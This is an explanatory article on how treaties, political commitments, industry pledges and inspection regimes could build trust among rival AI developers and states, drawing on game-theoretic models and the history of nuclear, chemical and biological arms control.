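# Treaties and multilateral agreements as a means of building trust among AI developers and states

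## What does it mean for rivals to trust an agreement?

Treaties and other multilateral agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would be formal promises by states, companies or both to limit how they build and use the most capable systems. States have long made such promises about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Proposals to do the same for AI rest on the hope that rival builders could come to rely on one another's restraint, although no authority above them can compel it.

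The difficulty arises even with only two parties. Suppose two developers, or two states, would each slow down if sure the other would too. Neither can see inside the other's data centres. Each fears that slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, and suspects the rival is reasoning the same way. So both continue at full speed, though both would prefer to slow down together.

Something close to this happened in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. As the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), any leading company could in theory slow down at any time, but the industry's proposals depended on rivals acting together and, to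 some extent, on regulation.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models at a given time. To build one, a company first needs compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips supply. It buys or rents these chips in very large numbers and houses them in data centres, the biggest of which use as much electricity as a city.

The chips then spend weeks or months on the training run, processing an enormous amount of text, code and images while software gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the material well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding good answers and successful actions. The result is a file of the adjusted numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has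 the model.

After training a model, the developer runs it for customers or for its own researchers, on much the same kind of chip used in training. The developer can make the finished model more capable by giving it software tools or more time to work on a problem. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the protections its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them.

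Outsiders can see only some of this. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect satellites and other intelligence to spot data centres big enough for an attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. It is harder to tell what happens inside, because the same hardware can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. The owners also have reasons to keep outsiders out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, while companies fear losing the ideas that keep them ahead.

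### Three sources of trust

Trust here means expecting another party to keep its word, with enough confidence to act on that expectation. The word covers expectations that rest on three different grounds, and agreements can supply some of these grounds far better than others.

One ground for trust is belief in the other party's good character, but Washington and Beijing have very little of this belief in each other. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported for the Chinese newspaper Global Times that experts in China saw the American debate about slowing down as a shared effort to contain their country. Their view had some basis, since Amodei combined his call for pacing with support for restrictions on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.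 On the American side, Qi cites House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Signing a treaty would not reduce these suspicions.

Confidence in the other party's incentives is less demanding. One government may think another unprincipled and still expect it to keep a promise, because breaking the promise would hurt it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if two states both understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence was, and each could show the other that it reasoned reliably, they would need little else. Inspections would mainly help them start cooperating. An agreement can strengthen incentives by penalizing a breach, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that this can add enough when national survival is at stake, since no realistic commitment between states would outweigh it. States therefore mostly need an incentive for restraint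 before they negotiate.

The last ground for trust is confidence that the other side would get caught if it cheated, and agreements have the most to offer here. A written text defines what counts as cheating, which a general promise to "slow down" leaves open. It can also give outsiders access they would not otherwise get. Amodei's first proposal was for embedded evaluators, outside experts with offices, badges and laptops inside an AI company. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts", in words quoted by The Indian Express, whether the company does what it claims. Specialists call gathering and judging such evidence verification, and behaviour that matches the agreement compliance. Detection does little good unless it comes in time and the other parties can respond. But the parties don't need to believe in a rival's good character to rely on it, and that belief may come later, after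 inspectors have found nothing wrong for years.

### Kinds of agreement, and whom they bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whether it is called a convention, a protocol or an accord. Only states that consent to a treaty have obligations under it, so it does not bind companies directly. To restrict private industry through a treaty, each government has to turn the restriction into national law and then license, inspect and punish its own firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges every member state to prohibit people and companies within its jurisdiction from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do.

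An AI treaty would have to bind developers through their governments. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling for training runs, OpenAI would answer to the US government under whatever statute Congress had passed, and a Chinese developer would answer to the Chinese government. Either government could sign in good faith and still fail to deliver because its legislature stalled or its regulator lacked engineers. A rival therefore has to judge both the company and the government that regulates it.

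Political commitments are public promises that create no legal duty. Governments can make them quickly and sometimes very loosely. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The public learned of the agreement when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Without a published text, neither side can hold the other to the agreement.

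Industry pledges are the corporate version of a political commitment. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators is one, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. A pledge has the advantage over a treaty of coming directly from the people who run the training, without needing a legislature's approval. But it doesn't bind governments or companies that stay out. It may also conflict with competition law, which restricts what rivals can agree to. According to The Indian Express, Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

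Unlike all of these, confidence-building measures such as hotlines and data exchanges reduce misunderstanding without limiting what anyone may build. War on the Rocks's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) traces the practice to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and made an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea in 1972. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is another such measure. War on the Rocks describes these measures as voluntary and non-binding, which is usually right, although the 1972 agreement was a formal one between two governments. States can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the military information it had promised under the Vienna Document,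 a European arrangement. War on the Rocks sees some value even in such cases, because a state that departs from an agreed routine gives its neighbours early warning.

### Would a rival cheat if it were sure of your restraint?

How much an agreement has to accomplish depends on what each party would do if it were certain that the other was holding back. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, distinguishes two cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In an assurance game, each party does better by holding back, as long as its rival does too. The payoffs below for the two games differ in a single number.

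| You | Your rival | Your payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Your payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 10 | 10 |
| Race | Restrain | 12 | 2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0 |

The rival's payoffs mirror yours. The assurance-game numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, who call the game a trust dilemma. (Their table reverses the two mixed cases, which would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival. The order here matches the game their text describes.) Other writers call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. A 2026 commentary in Fortune applied the stag hunt to the United States and China, with the stag standing partly for avoiding dangerous mistakes.

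In the prisoner's dilemma, you race even if you are certain that your rival will hold back, because racing gives you 12 instead of 10. Your rival does the same, and you both end up with 1. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone. Repeated dealings can also make restraint worthwhile, provided that each side can detect a breach and respond to it.

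In the assurance game, the only reason to race is fear that the other side is racing. Even imperfect information can remove that fear. With the payoffs in the table, restraint is the better choice if you think the chance that your rival will also show restraint is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one in two. The worse the race looks compared with the deal, the less certainty each party needs. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that far from perfect verification could sustain a deal on superintelligence.

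### Which game are AI developers playing?

Researchers disagree, largely because they differ on how bad the risks are. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives an exact dividing line. In the study, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thought on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

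Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and in an assurance game if it is less than c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Governments that estimate the shared cost, c, at 10 will then race even against a restrained rival, while governments that estimate it at 25 will not. Raising governments' estimates of c is thus one way out of the dilemma. Another is a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI, which would raise B and so reduce the advantage of coming first.

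Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing has already accepted a high c. That case assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other great power. If so, it would be just as dangerous to a state that lost control of it, a rival with nuclear weapons might attack before it was finished, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own country's constitution. The argument is strong against people who hold that assumption, but it applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

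They also show how beliefs about a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. It would decide against building if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, and a verified agreement would be meant to lower that estimate.

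Other models leave less room for agreement. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts the two countries in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and finds that they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, in any single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so neither would want a deal. Game theorists call this Deadlock. But unsafe players also accumulate a risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so restraint is better for both once the risk passes about 13%. Players who put the risk at 2% would therefore still see a Deadlock, while players who put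 it at 30% would see a benefit in mutual restraint.

The two sides may not even be in the same position. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard who each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and they hardly need a treaty. If both fear it too little, they race. The assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust, lies between these two situations. In a fourth, which they call Subversion, a frightened leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake. Pausing is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage and harder when the rivals are nearly equal. If the Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed are right that their country is closing the gap, a pause should,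 on this model, become harder to reach unless fear of catastrophe also grows. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing but concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

Companies are probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma than states are, because most of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the firm that caused it. Harack offers a partial counterargument that the whole industry could lose its future after an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, whichever firm was at fault.

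Negotiators cannot directly observe which game the other side believes it is in. A party that intends to race has an incentive to say it would gladly stop if others did, because saying so requires no sacrifice and might persuade a rival to slow down.

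## When does a party keep an agreement that nobody can force it to keep?

A party that would gain by cheating today may still keep its word if cheating would ruin an arrangement it wants to have tomorrow. The model behind this idea is a prisoner's dilemma that the same players face repeatedly. According to Xinyuan Dai's *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), this model has shaped much of the study of international institutions since the mid-1980s.

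### How likely does detection have to be?

Suppose two developers, or two states, have agreed to hold back. Each year, mutual restraint gives each a payoff of 3. A party that secretly races while the other holds back gets 5, and if both race, each gets 1. Each party values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today. A cheat has a probability p of being caught each year, and once it is caught, both sides race permanently. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

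Keeping the agreement for good is worth 3 + (0.9 × 3) + (0.9² × 3) and so on, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30. Racing for good is worth 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. A party that cheats for as long as it can gets 5 now. A year later, either the rival has caught it and it is left with 10, or it is undetected and in the same position as before. If V is the value of cheating, then:

V = 5 + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)V]

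Cheating stops being worthwhile when V falls to 30. Substituting 30 for V on both sides gives 30 = 32 − 18p, so p is 1/9, or about 0.11. Inspectors who take nine years on average to catch a cheat would be just good enough. Such weak detection can work because a cheat gains only 2 a year but loses 20 when caught, the difference between 30 and 10.

The required chance of detection, p, depends heavily on how patient a party is. With these payoffs, it is (1 − d) ÷ d, where d is the weight the party gives to next year's payoff. If d is 0.7, p has to be 0.43. If d is 0.5, even certain detection is only just enough. A company that fears running out of money within two years has a low d, and so does a government that expects someone to win the AI race soon. A shorter response to a breach also raises the required p. If both sides raced for only five years and then went back to restraint, p would have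 to be 0.27 even with d at 0.9.

### What a decisive win changes

Now suppose each undetected year of cheating also brings a 5% chance of a decisive win worth 100, after which the rival can no longer retaliate. In AI, this might be a system that let its owner overcome any other state's defences. The equation becomes:

V = 5 + 0.9 × [10p + (1 − p)(0.05 × 100 + 0.95V)]

With V again at 30, the equation is 30 = 35.15 − 21.15p, so p is about 0.24. Inspectors now have to catch the cheat in about four years on average, instead of nine. If the yearly chance of a win were 20%, p would have to be 0.48.

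An agreement therefore needs better detection the more a hidden project could achieve before anyone noticed it. Weak checks might be enough for a promise to publish safety tests, because a company gains little by breaking it, but they would not be enough for a ban on superintelligence if a few months of secret training could decide who wins. The parties may also disagree about how likely a secret project is to win. A government that puts the chance at 20% a year will demand inspections that a rival who puts it at 5% considers excessive, even if both are honest.

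*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) points out that retaliation has the same weakness in civil wars. The threat of it can't protect a power-sharing deal, because the faction that gains power can eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them with a single breach.

Fearon's own model uses a delay instead of a probability. The delay is the time the other side takes to notice a breach and respond to it, and the cheat profits throughout. With the payoffs above and no decisive prize, his condition would hold for a delay of up to about six and a half years. Slow politicians add to the delay just as slow inspectors do, so a treaty with excellent monitoring could still fail if governments took years to agree on a response.

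### Long horizons and hard bargaining

Fearon shows that patience, which makes agreements easier to keep, can also make them harder to reach. Before two states can enforce a deal, they have to agree on its terms. Each prefers different terms and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in first. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more each gains from getting the terms it prefers, and the more reason it has to wait.

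In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth about 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome his model allows, the two sides agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. If they discounted the future by only 1% a year, the average wait would be ten years by his formula. This result is partly due to his assumption that only two deals are available. When the parties can offer any compromise in between, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience causes delay.

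Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In a memo of June 1955, John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Both countries were paying for the arms race, but Dulles expected better terms later. An American official who believes chip export controls will steadily widen the lead over China has a similar reason to put off an AI treaty, as does a Chinese official who expects to catch up.

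The terms also affect whether a deal lasts. Fearon finds that if two states would suffer equally without an agreement, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to break it. A treaty that froze the leader's advantage in AI would have this problem.

### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

Some scholars think this approach exaggerates deliberate cheating. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, trace most breaches to vague treaty language, governments that lack the means to keep their promises, and social or economic changes that overtake the original plan. They also hold that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They regard both the view that states usually comply and the view that states cheat whenever it benefits them as untested starting assumptions. Their approach became known as the managerial school because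 it treats breaches as problems to manage with clearer rules and practical help. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, says this school considers formal enforcement provisions almost irrelevant.

A party could easily breach an AI treaty in good faith. A limit on training compute, for example, might not make clear whether training after the main run counts toward it. Treating every such dispute as cheating would make the agreement less valuable. Suppose an honest party in the first example faced a 5% chance each year that its rival would wrongly conclude it had cheated, after which both would race permanently. Keeping the agreement would then be worth about 24 instead of 30, and the p needed to deter real cheating would rise from 0.11 to 0.21. A procedure for settling disputes before anyone retaliates therefore makes real cheating easier to deter.

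Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states have mostly complied with treaties and that enforcement has played little part in this. But they argue that treaties often required little more than states would have done anyway. If so, the record is poor evidence of whether states would keep treaties that demand real sacrifice. A ceiling on frontier training would demand it, since companies could not build the products they expect to be most valuable.

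Fearon adds that governments rarely negotiate seriously when they expect a deal to be unenforceable. Researchers who study only the negotiations that took place will then find little worry about cheating, because the cases that raised the most worry were never negotiated. Expected punishment can also matter when an agreement has no enforcement clause. Dai notes that Downs and his co-authors found it played an important role in some US-Soviet arms agreements of this kind.

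Fearon isn't fully persuaded by Downs and his co-authors, however. If only fear of cheating kept governments from making much more valuable agreements, their leaders should have been unhappy about it and looking hard for better ways to monitor one another. He thinks disagreement over the terms for ending the arms race held up American and Soviet leaders in the 1950s more than fear of cheating did.

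### Showing good intentions at a cost

A party can also try to show that it doesn't intend to cheat by making a sacrifice that a party planning to cheat would not make. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that such costly signals can work between trustworthy parties if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Not every sacrifice meets this condition, as the earlier payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game show. If a party that wants mutual restraint persuades a suspicious rival to stop racing, it gets 10 instead of 1, a gain of 9. A party that plans to race anyway gets 12 instead of 1, a gain of 11. The rival therefore can't tell them apart by a gesture that lowers either party's payoff by 5, since the cheat has even more reason to make it. The gesture must be a greater sacrifice for a cheat than for an honest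 party. A large donation to safety research would cost both the same. Giving outside evaluators permanent access would come closer to meeting the condition, because it would obstruct a secret project much more than an honest developer's work.

International relations scholars disagree about how often states can find such a signal. Offensive realists argue that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Others reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a sacrifice large enough to be believed but not too dangerous to make. Yoder and Haynes (2020) point out that there is little empirical work on when two well-meaning states can build trust. Kydd (2005), in *Trust and mistrust in international relations*, argues that states that mistrust each other enough may attack now for fear of being attacked later.

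### When inspection reveals too much

Even an honest party may have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a model in which one state can arm in secret while another watches. The watching state can attack, build up its own forces or offer concessions in return for restraint. If its own intelligence is good enough, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise a deal requires the first state to accept inspections, which make cheating easier to detect but may also show the watching state how to win a war or an arms race.

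Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, a condition much like the threshold for p above. They must also reveal little enough of military value that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 24% yearly chance of detection, but any inspection that achieved more than 15% would expose the location of every vital military computer. No level of inspection would then meet both requirements, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

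Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, even if cheating were very tempting and the response slow. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Until then, both sides would have saved the cost of arming. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

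The trade-off is more severe for some weapons than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Bomb-making is quick, small in scale and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, and checking for it could require inspecting many military bases. AI resembles both cases, since large data centres are easy to find but forbidden training runs are hard to detect.

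The trade-off also gets worse when other secrets are close to the thing being inspected. The computers that train a frontier model may also hold customers' data, military work and the methods that keep a company ahead. One way to avoid this problem would be a broader ban that outsiders could check from a distance. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make limits on armies easier to monitor. The AI equivalent would be a cap on all large data centres. But Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states that want to limit a military technology do not want to lose its valuable civilian uses.

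Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. For each period, they look at how officials judged the temptation to cheat, what their own intelligence services could detect, and what inspectors might expose.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction was at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam. The US Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior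 American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The other two periods also fit the pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or aircraft, which only inspectors could have checked. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had run down. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed on limits that satellites could check, or on inspections narrow enough to protect other secrets.

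The evidence shows that governments in very different circumstances worried about the trade-off, but it doesn't show that this was always the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety and relied on what officials said about their reasons. Fearon notes that the American military often used objections about monitoring to cover its dislike of a deal's terms. The same doubt would arise if an AI company cited trade secrets when it turned inspectors away, since it might be protecting its methods or hiding a breach.

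### Can rivals know too much about each other?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an AI race in which information can be dangerous for another reason. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking fewer precautions makes a team faster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

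Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
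| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

With two teams, the risk of disaster is lowest when neither knows either team's capability and highest when both know both. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader also knows exactly how close the second team is. With enmity at 1, a leader only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, accepting an 80% risk of disaster. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. More teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

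The result depends on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, that less safety always means more speed, and that all teams dislike one another equally. Each team also chooses its safety level once, on its own, so the model leaves out the detection and retaliation described above. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that agreements could let teams escape the resulting race to the bottom, but warn that keeping capabilities secret may hinder the trust needed to reach such agreements.

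A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also models races in which a small lead does not settle the outcome. When capabilities are public in these races, rivals who are close may cut corners on safety, while rivals who are far apart may feel less pressure to do so. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, the second effect is stronger and openness reduces the risk.

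Both models are about knowing how capable a rival is, not whether it has kept a promise. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had stayed below a compute limit without revealing to rivals how good its latest model was. But the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice, because inspectors who examine a training run closely enough to rule out cheating may also learn how far ahead the developer is.

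## What did arms control achieve between states that distrusted each other?

Governments have already tried many of these ideas in controlling nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The five treaties in the table range from one with no inspectors to one that stationed foreign inspectors outside a missile factory for thirteen years.

| Treaty | What it limits | Who checks | Main known or alleged cheating | Position in early December 2026 |
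|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons outside five recognised nuclear states | International Atomic Energy Agency | Iraq, found after a war; North Korea, found by sampling | In force; North Korea has left |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Nobody | Soviet Union, exposed by a leak and defectors | In force, still without inspectors |
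| INF Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range | Each other's inspectors until 2001, and satellites | Russia, according to US intelligence | Ended in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | All chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Syria, found by investigating attacks | In force; declared stockpiles destroyed |
| New START (2010) | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | Each other's inspectors until 2020, and satellites | Russia refused inspections; no clear breach of the limits | Expired in February 2026 |

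### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this arrangement partly because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military value.

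The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons, under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

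The Soviet Union blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and it took more than a decade to disprove this. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

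Even without inspectors there was some chance of detection, but it was low enough for a huge programme to run for about seventeen years after the treaty took effect. The lack of inspections also hurt honest parties, since the United States had no agreed way to show that it was complying. Ken Alibek, another senior defector, said he and his colleagues had believed that the Americans were secretly cheating too.

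Negotiators spent 1995 to 2001 drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and American defences against biological attack. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, and states have not yet resolved it for biology. A 2026 paper, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, expects that states would struggle to reach consensus on new obligations under the convention.

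### Foreign inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while inspectors from the other country watched.

They also had to make sure that nobody built new ones. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk was hard to monitor because it still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors could measure and X-ray anything big enough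 to hold an SS-20. They didn't need to enter the workshops, so most of the factory's secrets stayed protected.

The limit of zero also helped, because a single SS-20 would have proved a breach. If the treaty had allowed each side a hundred missiles, inspectors would have had to find and count them all.

The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to American officials, Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they suggested that Russia could fire a missile of banned range from a mobile launcher.

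Russia denied this, said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. Neither country accepted the other's evidence, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. Keeping the inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have prevented the dispute, since a different company developed the 9M729. Intelligence services still have to watch for cheating everywhere that resident inspectors are not stationed.

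### Counting warheads under New START

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Checking a limit took more cooperation than checking a ban. The two sides exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber a unique number, and notified each other when they moved them. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.

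A few spot checks can be effective. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year at random. They would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile that year, far above the 11% and 24% needed to deter cheating in the previous section's examples. If the country overloaded only 1% of its missiles, the chance would fall to about 10%, but the country would also gain very little.

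The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia refused to restart them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. It also stopped the data exchanges, although both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits.

Washington never accused Moscow of exceeding New START's limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. In the same report, Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, said that American intelligence could tell without Russian help whether Moscow was breaking its promises. But the US State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how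 many warheads each missile carries. Losing the inspectors therefore made the Americans less certain, even if it didn't lead to a large build-up.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but according to Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov the United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He cited China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START had not covered. China replied that it would be unfair to ask it to join while its arsenal was so much smaller.

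Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. The two countries also agreed to restore contacts between their armed forces. When the six months ended, there was still no dialogue on a successor treaty, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. A day later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to speak of a renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, as reported in Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

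Some of the older confidence-building measures have lasted better because they require little of the states involved. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches and run centres that exchange messages around the clock, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations. China has few such arrangements with the United States, though it voluntarily gave warning of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

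### An inspectorate for 193 states

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, too many to send inspectors to one another, so they set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a class of weapon under international supervision. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors confirmed their destruction. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023.

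Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Under rules called managed access, the hosts can cover papers and equipment unrelated to the inspection. There is still a trade-off between checking and secrecy, but chemical companies have been willing to accept it.

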